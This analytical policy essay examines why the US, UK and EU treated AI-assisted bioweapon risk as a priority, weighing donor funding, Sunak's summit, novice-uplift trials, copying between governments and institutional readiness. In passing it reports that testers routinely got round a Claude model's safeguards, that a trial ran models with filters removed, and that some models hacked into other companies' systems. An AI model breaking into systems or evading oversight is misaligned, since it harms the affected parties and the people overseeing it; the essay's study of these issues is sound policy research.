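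In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy awarded $2.87 million for fellowships in technology policy, and listed the grant under both biosecurity and AI. By October 2023, the Horizon Institute, a non-profit that grew out of this programme, had placed fellows in several Senate offices, including those of all three senators leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of such fellows.

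Research organisations received much larger sums. RAND got $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May to study biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October, bringing the year's total to $26 million.

That October, Biden signed his executive order on AI, which RAND had helped to write. In a letter on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, cited a report saying that RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts, especially for the part on safety and security. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND official Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before the signing. Alstott had stressed biosecurity, and Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that the testimony "underscored the fright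 that exists in my soul". Cruz's letter is partisan and also accuses the administration of a censorship campaign. RAND's spokesperson said RAND had only made initial recommendations for some provisions.

RAND's work on the order is the strongest evidence that donors mattered, because it connects a grant to the text of a policy. But RAND is itself close to the security institutions. It has done research for the American military since the 1940s, and its president, Jason Matheny, previously ran the intelligence agencies' research arm and worked in Biden's White House. Officials may have listened to RAND because it was already part of the national-security world, which would fit the legibility explanation well.

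Donors can also influence which dangers experts study. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and it has funded CNAS, SecureBio and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Because these organisations share a funder, their warnings about AI and biology are not fully independent of one another. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher who used to work at the Johns Hopkins center, said her superiors had pressed staff to focus on catastrophic biological risks in order to win grants. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first grant from Open Philanthropy in 2016. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* includes both statements, along with those of several researchers who would criticise the funder only anonymously.

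Money may also have affected which risks lawmakers heard about. Representative Ted Lieu told Politico that groups with technology money often warned him about existential threats but very rarely asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defended the grants by pointing out that people had called its work on pandemics speculative until COVID-19. Horizon says it does not choose fellows for their views on long-term AI risk, although a 2022 document said the programme would consider candidates who shared its funder's interest in global catastrophes. Lazzaro (2023), in a newsletter for Fortune, called the influence covert. This description is only partly fair, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, even a small one of $198,000 for a biosecurity workshop that congressional staff attended.

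The biotechnology commission offers one good reason to doubt that donors' money was decisive. Its chair, Senator Todd Young, had a Horizon fellow in his office who worked mostly on the commission, yet the final report gave little space to the harms of biotechnology. One fellow can't control a commission, but the case shows that having a funded expert in the room does not ensure the result a donor might want.

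The network's political opponents also kept the biological part of its agenda. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Open Philanthropy of spending "propaganda money" to frighten Americans about AI. As evidence, he cited polls in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The polls don't show what caused the difference. Yet Sacks was one of the officials in charge of the AI Action Plan, which called for testing models for biological risk. He is very unlikely to have included those tests to please Open Philanthropy, though its earlier grants may have helped make the idea seem normal.

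In Britain, critics focused on the people around Sunak. The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, examined the business ties of his advisers. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparations for the Bletchley summit, was on leave from Entrepreneur First, an investment company whose investors included two co-founders of DeepMind. Byline Times (2023) reported on this investigation and added that the Frontier AI Taskforce included followers of effective altruism. Neither account shows that an adviser changed a particular decision about biology.

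Some of the connections also have an innocent explanation. Very few people in 2023 understood the leading models, and most of them worked for AI companies or knew people who did. Jade Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI to become the AI Safety Institute's chief technology officer, according to Perrigo's *Jade Leung* (2024). ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), an official advice letter about Sunak taking a paid post at Anthropic, dates from more than a year after he left office, so the appointment is weak evidence about his motives in 2023.

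European critics have made similar complaints. AlgorithmWatch (2025), a German campaign group, argues that effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations, receive disproportionate resources. Donors' spending does not correspond well to what governments later spent, which weakens the case that it explains differences between them. Donors clearly spent a great deal in Washington, but the US government gave its testing institute much less than the UK government gave its own.

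### Sunak's summit

Rishi Sunak's decision to make AI safety a personal project, rather than institutional readiness, explains why the UK's AI safety institute had far more money than its American counterpart. When the three company heads came to Downing Street in May 2023, he surprised them by asking about the dangers of AI, TIME reported. He wanted to know why they had signed a statement comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit at Bletchley Park that November, where he launched the institute. The UK government promised it priority access to a new supercomputer.

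He did this despite much criticism. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, wrote a week before the summit that people were complaining about its narrow guest list and "doom-laden" focus on hypothetical risks. Vice President Harris had only just confirmed that she would attend, and the European Commission's president had not yet confirmed. A more cautious prime minister might have cancelled the summit or widened its agenda.

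Sunak did not work alone. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) describes Nitarshan Rajkumar as a leading figure behind the summit. Rajkumar had advised the technology department since 2022 and was the only AI researcher Ian Hogarth found there. Officials probably gave so much attention to biology because of the intelligence agencies' assessment and the companies' own lists, since Sunak's interest in extreme risks does not explain that focus.

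Sunak's influence also outlasted his time in office. Labour won the 2024 election and kept the institute, but narrowed its public mission. Under Sunak, the institute had invited grant applications on whether AI could reinforce social biases in transport and emergency services (Fortune, 2025). Labour said the institute would stop working on bias, but kept its work on biology. Sunak's leadership can explain why Britain moved so quickly and spent so much, but some other influence must explain why the work on biology survived the change of government.

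Sunak's choice explains much less of what happened in the United States. Biden signed his order two days before the summit, after months of work. At most, the summit gave the White House a reason to finish the order before it started.

### The pandemic and ChatGPT

COVID-19 showed political leaders in the US, UK and EU how much damage a single pathogen could do, and it left behind organisations they could copy or use. Sunak modelled his AI taskforce on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine unit, and the EU already had HERA, created in response to the pandemic. But COVID-19 also made natural outbreaks and laboratory leaks, which can happen without AI, just as frightening as attacks.

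ChatGPT's release better explains the timing of the UK's AI Safety Institute and AI Safety Summit. In 2022 the British government planned to leave AI to existing regulators, with a light touch. According to GovAI's *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the release that November strengthened fears that this would not be enough, and the institute and the summit followed. It also persuaded many politicians in other countries that AI mattered.

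Anna Eshoo wrote to the White House about AI and biosecurity five weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and Open Philanthropy had begun funding fellows even earlier. ChatGPT seems to have given people who were already worried a large audience. It is hard to see why it would have drawn that audience's attention to biological weapons, since its most visible early effects were on homework, office work and the spread of false information.

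Governments made biology a priority even though it has had no shock like the one Anthropic's Mythos caused in cybersecurity. In September 2026 Chivers quoted an AI safety expert who warned that a "'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio" was coming.

### What models could do for novices

Governments might simply have responded to the models' growing capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer nearly the same models in the US, UK and EU, so these capabilities could explain why all three governments became concerned at about the same time, but they can hardly explain the differences between the governments.

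*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the best public evidence on capability, a trial that the American research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

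Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. Together, the tasks used harmless materials to imitate the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

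The models may still have helped. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance, and on average they got further through the steps of each one. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight disadvantage) to 2.62. The trial could also easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that, by the researchers' later calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

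During the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. If officials are like the participants without AI, they may overestimate how much a chatbot can help a terrorist.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based tasks, found a much larger benefit. Novices answered questions and wrote code, and access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one long virology task, though, novices with and without access did about equally well. AISI's study of written protocols also found a large benefit.

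| Study and task | Internet only | With AI models | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site: three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.78 |
| Active Site: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.8 |
| Computer study: questions and coding | About 5% | Over 17% | 4.2 |
| AISI: writing a feasible protocol | Not given | Not given | 4.7 |

The upper end of the trial's range for the core tasks corresponds to an odds ratio of roughly 3. AISI's estimate of 4.7 is well above that, so chance probably does not explain the whole gap. The most natural explanation is that models help people much more with plans than with laboratory work. This is less certain because AISI says novices with a model succeeded at hard tasks in its unpublished laboratory studies.

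One of the trial's senior researchers wrote that the result "surprised many experts", in an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the participants with AI would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk became much more alike after they saw the result and one another's answers. They also thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

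A later analysis suggests that part of the problem was bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' notebooks and conversations for SecureBio and RAND. They concentrated on a task with a planning step that people could complete on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choices at this step, of whom 12 went on to succeed in the laboratory, or 21%. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked:

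*12 ÷ 29 = 41%*

So the practical work may have been less of an obstacle than it first seemed. But the 29 people who planned correctly may also have been the most careful workers, in which case 41% would be too high for everyone else. The reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to the risk in December 2026. Repeating it with newer models would be more useful than arguing further about the old ones.

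Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines how far biosecurity tests of AI models are from measuring the real danger. He spent years at Signature Science, a government contractor that also helps test Anthropic's models. One trial was closer to real life than a set of questions, but left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project.

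Two of the trial's funders were the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies and might have preferred a more reassuring result, and Sentinel Bio, which pays for work against biological threats and might have preferred a more alarming one. Each had one person on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The published main result was less alarming than most predictions, which counts against the suspicion that funders in this field simply buy frightening findings.

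The largest laboratory trial did not find uplift, and it seems to have had little effect on policy. Governments had begun to worry in 2023 without strong evidence of uplift, and they remained worried after the trial. The White House left biology out of its legislative framework a month after the trial came out, but probably because it was focused on new hacking abilities. Britain announced new spending on biosecurity that October.

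### Governments that copied each other

The US, the UK and the EU also learned about the risk from one another. At Bletchley in November 2023, before AISI had published any tests, all three joined 26 other countries in signing a declaration that said they were especially concerned about AI's risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Britain and the United States copied institutions as well as wording. *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (Kinnard, 2023) reports that Harris used her trip to Britain to announce an American institute that would work with the British one. In April 2024 the two governments signed an agreement to make their tests, standards and research compatible. That November and December, their institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had examined before release for capabilities that included biology. They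 also found that people could "routinely" get round the Claude model's safeguards. Such joint tests meant that a British minister and an American official could cite the same experiment when giving the same warning.

The summit also led to a shared account of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations worked on the first version, which came out in May 2024. Staff from the AI Security Institute organised the work. The report was modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments.

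Some people advised more than one government. Yoshua Bengio chaired the international report, sat on the British institute's advisory board and helped lead the drafting of the EU's code. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, advised Britain's taskforce in 2023 and became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. An adviser who considers biological weapons a leading danger can put that view into several official documents, which readers may then mistake for the independent judgements of several people.

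Copying explains why governments used similar wording, but not why they left some risks out. In a speech at the US Embassy in London the day before she joined the summit, Harris called for attention to the "full spectrum" of AI's risks, including harms that people were already suffering. The EU took the same view in its first draft of the code, but then dropped discrimination from the main list of risks. Britain later turned away from bias too, and Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that this change had major effects abroad. Governments were selective, so something made biological risk easier to copy than other risks. Familiar institutions and the scale of the potential harm are two possible reasons.

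Copying is also a problem for the whole comparison. In the 1880s the statistician Francis Galton raised it against the anthropologist Edward Tylor, who had compared marriage customs in hundreds of societies. Galton asked how many of those societies had developed their customs independently, because neighbours who borrow from each other are not separate pieces of evidence. Statisticians use a simple formula for the number of independent cases that a group of similar ones is worth:

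*independent cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Here *n* is the number of cases and *r* is the correlation between them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Nobody has measured *r* for these governments. If it were 0.5, the three would count as 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5, independent cases, and if it were 0.8, they would count as about 1.2.

Because the three governments copy each other, their agreement is weaker evidence for the legibility explanation. The copying also weakens some of the apparent evidence against it, such as the EU's decision to make biological risk compulsory in its code despite having the least biodefense capacity of the three. If American officials adopted the risk because their institutions made it familiar, and the EU then took the wording from Washington through the G7, existing institutions would still have mattered a great deal, but they would have been American institutions rather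 than the EU's own.

Copying tends to make governments more alike, so their remaining differences are more informative than their shared wording. The EU signed the same declaration as Britain and the United States and read the same scientific report, but chose binding duties and a small testing staff. Britain and the United States used some of the same tests on the same models, but spent very different amounts on them.

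## Whether institutional readiness predicts prominence

The evidence contradicts the legibility explanation's predictions about order, timing and contrast with other AI risks. Its other two predictions, about form and change, are undecided. The contradictions are only weak evidence against the explanation, because they come from just three governments, which copy one another.

### How much three cases can show

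A perfect match between readiness and prominence would come up by luck one time in six. Researchers who use statistical tests usually want odds of one in twenty or longer before they dismiss chance. Having several indicators of prominence to choose from makes the problem worse. If four indicators were independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them would match the order of readiness by luck is:

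*1 − (5/6)⁴ = 52%*

Someone who tried all four and reported only the best would find a match about half the time, even if readiness had no effect.

A case is most useful for testing the legibility explanation when rival explanations predict a different outcome. The United States is an easy case. The legibility explanation predicts high prominence there because the country had the largest biodefense apparatus, but the rival explanations predict the same because the leading AI companies and the biggest donors are also mostly American. The EU is a hard case because its central institutions had no biodefense laboratory, so the legibility explanation predicts that they gave the risk little attention. Britain is a hard case only by comparison with the United States, and the two were too similar in readiness for the comparison to be very informative.

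Tracing who acted first, and why, gets more evidence out of each case. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test, two of which are useful here. An explanation must pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing proves little. Passing a "smoking gun" test nearly proves an explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation only slightly. The legibility explanation passes the hoop test only if biodefense staff took part in the early decisions. The smoking gun would be a memo in which a biodefense agency asked for action on AI before any politician had shown interest. Nobody has published such a memo in the US, the UK or the EU, though it would probably be secret if it existed.

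### The order of the governments

| Indicator | Order on prominence | Same as the order of readiness? |
|---|---|---|
| First major action | US or UK first, depending on what counts; EU last | Partly |
| Place on short official lists | Roughly level | No |
| Public money for testing AI models | UK far ahead; US and EU hard to separate | No |
| Binding duties on AI developers | EU first; US and UK have none | No |

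No indicator clearly ranks the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU in the predicted order. That test may be too strict, since it is unclear whether the US or the UK was better prepared. A weaker version of the prediction is only that the EU should come last. The EU comes last outright on one of the four indicators, while chance alone would put it last on about 1.3 of them (4 × 1/3).

The evidence therefore contradicts the prediction about order, mainly because of the EU's binding duties. But the EU borrowed its wording from the US, so its choice was not fully independent. The duties also cover every systemic risk, so they are poor evidence that lawmakers were thinking about biology in particular.

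### Who moved first

American biodefense specialists were at least close to the early decisions. By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, three former officials said in *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). That was more than a year after the executive order of October 2023, but such a team could explain why biology featured so strongly in it. The United States therefore probably passes the hoop test.

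The agencies with the laboratories and budgets took up the risk later. Homeland Security's weapons office assessed it because the order required it to. In Britain, the public record suggests that the prime minister's circle and the intelligence agencies took up the risk, and in Brussels the EU's own specialists played no visible part. Anthropic had published its list of dangerous capabilities before any of the three governments made a major decision.

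The record contradicts the prediction in Britain and the EU. In the United States, the answer depends on whether presidential staff count as a biodefense body, which seems fair since biological threats were their job. The prediction was also that such bodies would act first, but a member of Congress and an AI company's chief executive had both publicly warned of the risk before the order. Overall, the evidence contradicts the prediction about timing, and most of the remaining doubt comes from secrecy.

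### Inherited tools

The evidence does not settle the prediction about form. American officials relied heavily on DNA screening, conditions on research grants and export controls, all of which predate the concern about AI. The EU relied on safety duties for software companies, a tool no biodefense body had ever used. Britain combined old and new approaches, with a new institute to test AI models and a new laboratory whose first tasks are the traditional work of detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines.

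However, counting familiar tools may be the wrong way to test the influence of old institutions. DNA screening is a sensible answer to the risk because it works whichever model produced a design. Even a government with no biodefense history might choose it, so its popularity is weak evidence of institutional influence. A familiar tool that fits the problem badly is better evidence, because a government looking only for the best tool would not pick it. Vaccines and outbreak detection come closer, since neither stops a model from helping an attacker, but both would still be useful after an attack. The evidence for the institutional explanation is therefore moderate at best.

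Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think the merging of AI and biology is changing the threat in ways that strain traditional national-security frameworks. If they are right, the risk is harder for institutions to make sense of than the explanation assumes. They have a reason to stress the poor fit with existing frameworks, because they propose new institutions, but some of them have experience running the old ones.

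### Biology beside cyberattack, nuclear weapons and loss of control

Comparing several AI risks within one government is a better test than comparing governments, because the politicians, companies and drafting habits are the same for every risk. Four risks can also be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match between readiness and prominence would be much less likely to occur by chance.

If the strength of the institutions that dealt with each danger before 2022 predicted its prominence, nuclear weapons would rank first, followed by cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. By late 2026 the actual ranking was quite different.

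| Risk | Older bodies | United States | United Kingdom | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Strongest | Tests with Anthropic since 2024, but little attention in 2026 | Seldom named separately | Compulsory, as part of CBRN |
| Cyberattack | Strong | Highest | High, with new money and a bill | Compulsory |
| Biological weapons | Divided among agencies | Missing from the June order, back in the September accord | £165 million in October, unmentioned on 30 November | Compulsory, as part of CBRN |
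| Loss of control | None | Low, but rising after hacking incidents | Highest | Compulsory |

In the United States, cyberattack had moved clearly ahead of biological weapons. Executive Order 14409 lets the government ask for early access to a "covered frontier model", and a model qualifies only through its hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, according to the White House text. CAISI had signed agreements with companies a month earlier, which the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) overlooks when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release. But the president himself took up such testing because of hacking, and his order left biology out.

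In at least one case, the administration went beyond voluntary review and required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No American official is publicly known to have required a suspension because of a model's biological capabilities.

Cyberattack's lead in prominence fits the prediction about contrast, but events explain its timing better than institutions do, because the NSA and its sister agencies were just as large in 2023. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, recalls that Anthropic slowed its model's release because it found the model's cyber potential hazardous. Institutions did not produce that shock, though they may affect how quickly officials can respond to one.

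Nuclear weapons fit the prediction worst. Responsibility for them was the clearest and the expertise the most secret, yet Mascellino's list of risks named in the September accord includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats but no nuclear ones. The accord does have a sentence asking companies to make sure that their models do not break into systems in unintended ways. Such break-ins are a mild form of loss of control, a risk that no established institution was responsible for.

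Britain provides the strongest evidence against the prediction. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement and called for a worldwide principle that humans must keep control. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Cyberattacks came next. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) cites £500 million in the Budget for testing AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and a bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. It does not mention biological weapons, and the closest it comes is a hope that AI will stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

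A single statement can mislead, as the two British releases in October showed. A cyberattack had just forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His government had announced £165 million for biosecurity only five weeks earlier. It is safer to conclude that loss of control had become at least as prominent as biology in Britain than that it had become permanently more prominent. But even equal prominence contradicts the prediction that risks that no institution is responsible for get less attention.

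A supporter of the explanation could reply that an institution was responsible for loss of control by then. Burnham drew on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which the institute's directors warned, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee it. This fits the legibility explanation, in which experts recognise a danger and have somebody to report it to. But the government founded the institute in 2023 partly because it was already worried about such dangers, so the institute can only explain why the worry lasted and grew, not why it began.

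According to CSET's account, the EU code gives CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation equal status. The AI Office's best-known enquiries in 2026 were about models that had hacked into other companies' systems, which involves both cyber offence and loss of control. The EU's list of risks therefore doesn't support the prediction, and its early enforcement is some evidence against it.

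The prediction would have looked better supported at the end of 2025. By then, American documents had mentioned weapons and cyberattack about three times as often as AI pursuing its own goals, and Britain had recently renamed its institute to emphasise security. Having no institution responsible for a risk may delay attention to it without preventing it. That claim is weaker than the original and harder to test, because someone would have to say in advance how long the delay should last.

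### American biodefense before and after the cuts

The United States shrank part of its biodefense apparatus after January 2025, which allows a comparison of the same government with more and fewer specialists.

Summer departures left the White House without a senior official for pandemic preparedness, biosecurity or biodefense, according to Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*. SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) reports that the office shrank from 15 employees in 2024 to two in 2026. Staff at NIAID, the government's main funder of infectious-disease research, were ordered to remove biodefense language from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

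AI biological risk stayed in the main AI documents after specialists left, dropped out only in spring 2026, and was back by September. Staffing was low for nearly all of this time, so it cannot easily explain why prominence fell and then recovered. If specialists had been keeping the risk prominent, it should have faded after they left and stayed faded.

The recovery suggests that fear of AI can help restore institutions, the reverse of the explanation that institutions produce the fear. By August 2026 the White House was trying to rebuild its biological defences, partly because officials increasingly feared that AI would make deadly pathogens easier to create. The following month the Atlantic Council called for more White House capacity, which suggests that the rebuilding was unfinished.

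The changes at NIAID are the best evidence for the prediction, because biodefense lost staff and visibility on the institute's website at the same time. But the same political leaders probably wanted both changes, in which case neither caused the other. The orders also concerned biodefense in general, so they are weak evidence about AI.

The evidence leans against the prediction about change but does not settle it. The cuts did not last long enough to test it properly, because the White House began to reverse them within two years. Many specialists also remained in the Pentagon and the national laboratories, where they could still brief anyone who asked.

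### How far a new British institute should lower belief

Britain gave the testing of AI models to a new institute outside its old biodefense bodies, which counts against the legibility explanation. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs in light of evidence, gives a way to work out how much. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not measurements.

Suppose that someone starts out 50% confident in the explanation. If it were true, they would expect Britain to use an existing body such as Dstl, the defence laboratory at Porton Down. But a new institute would not astonish them, because old agencies had few AI researchers and could not pay enough to attract more. They put the chance of a new institute at 30% if the explanation is true and 60% if it is false. Their confidence afterwards should be:

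*(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 33%*

The new institute lowers their confidence in the explanation from 50% to 33%, which is a real change but far from a refutation. The size of the drop depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the explanation is false than if it is true. Here it is twice as likely, 60% compared with 30%. If the 30% were 50% instead, confidence would fall only to 45%, and if it were 10%, confidence would fall to 14%.

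The higher figure may be closer to the truth, because ministers set up the institute to test for cyberattack and loss of control as well as biological risks, and no biodefense body could have done all three. If they had built an institute for biology alone while Porton Down was idle, that would have been much stronger evidence against the explanation.

The same person should then consider how the institute works. It recruited from the intelligence agencies and agreed to work with Dstl. Suppose that such links are 80% likely if the explanation is true and 50% likely if it is false, since any sensible institute might want them. Starting from 33%, confidence rises again:

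*(0.33 × 0.8) ÷ (0.33 × 0.8 + 0.67 × 0.5) = 44%*

Together, the two facts barely change the starting view. A critic who mentions only the new institute, or a supporter who mentions only the links to Porton Down, would make the British case look more decisive than it is. The calculation also treats all the alternative explanations as one group. If readiness were compared only with the explanation that Rishi Sunak's personal interest drove British policy, the institute would count more heavily against readiness, because a prime minister in a hurry would very probably create a new body.

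### Readiness and the form of the response

Older institutions may shape what a government does about AI biological risk more than they shape how highly it ranks that risk. This revised explanation fits the broad outline of the three cases. The United States, which had weapons laboratories and large intelligence agencies, turned to partly secret testing. The EU had little beyond market law and wrote a product rule. Britain set up a technical institute with close links to its security services.

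If governments have habitual ways of responding, each should handle different AI risks in the same way, and to a large extent they do. American tests of AI models for nuclear risk took place in a top secret computing environment, and the order of June 2026 calls for classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA both sets the standard for the hacking tests and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this arrangement because nobody outside can catch mistakes. The British institute tests models for risks from biology, cyberattack and loss of control. The EU uses one code for all the risks that it requires companies to address.

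This consistency supports the view that institutions mattered, but it weakens the case that biodefense institutions in particular did. The EU would probably have written a product rule whatever the state of its biological laboratories, because its treaties left it few other choices. Britain's biodefense capacity before 2022 does not predict the form of its response either, since ministers placed the work outside Porton Down, which was already equipped to take it on.

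Governments also copied one another. In 2024, Japan, Canada and South Korea set up AI safety institutes similar to the British and American ones, so governments with very different biodefense systems adopted much the same kind of institution within about a year.

The most serious objection is that any outcome can be described as the form of response that suited the institution. If the EU had built a secret laboratory, a supporter could have called it the natural choice for a union that lacked one. If it had done nothing, the supporter could have said that the EU's usual response is to leave security to member states. Form also overlaps with prominence, because a binding duty is both a form of response and a sign that a government takes a risk seriously.

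A fair test has to define the forms before looking at the results. Three questions with yes or no answers would do:

| Question | United States | United Kingdom | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the testing body draw on the government's own secret knowledge? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must developers of general-purpose models assess the biological risk? | No | No | Yes |
| Does an older biodefense body run the tests? | No | No | No |

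The United States and Britain have the same answers to these questions. "Secret testing" and "a technical institute" describe nearly the same arrangement. The revised explanation correctly separates the EU from the other two, but a random guess at which of the three differs would be right one time in three. Anyone who had read the EU's treaties could have done better without knowing anything about biodefense. The answers to the last question fit poorly with both versions of the explanation.

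Some future events would count clearly against the revised explanation. Congress could require developers to assess biological risk under a civilian regulator, with no role for the security agencies. The AI Office could run secret tests with French or German laboratories without any change in the EU's powers. Britain could make testing compulsory through ordinary product law. Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, but he has not said that developers will have to give them access.

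An American proposal shows why supporters of the revised explanation need to commit themselves beforehand. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the government sort AI models into hazard levels, as it does with nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. If Congress adopted it, supporters could point to its origins in nuclear and biological safety. Critics could reply, correctly under the three questions above, that binding rules with outside examiners are closer to the European approach than to anything the US government has done about AI so far.

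*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from the Belfer Center, makes nine predictions about such an attack that events could prove wrong. The revised explanation can be tested this way too, and the next test is self-improving AI, a danger for which no government had an institution before 2022. If the explanation is right, the United States will rely on voluntary and partly secret tests, and the EU will add duties to its code. Burnham hopes that the G20 will agree on common safeguards in 2027. If its members then check self-improving AI in much the same way, despite their different institutions, the revised explanation will have failed too.
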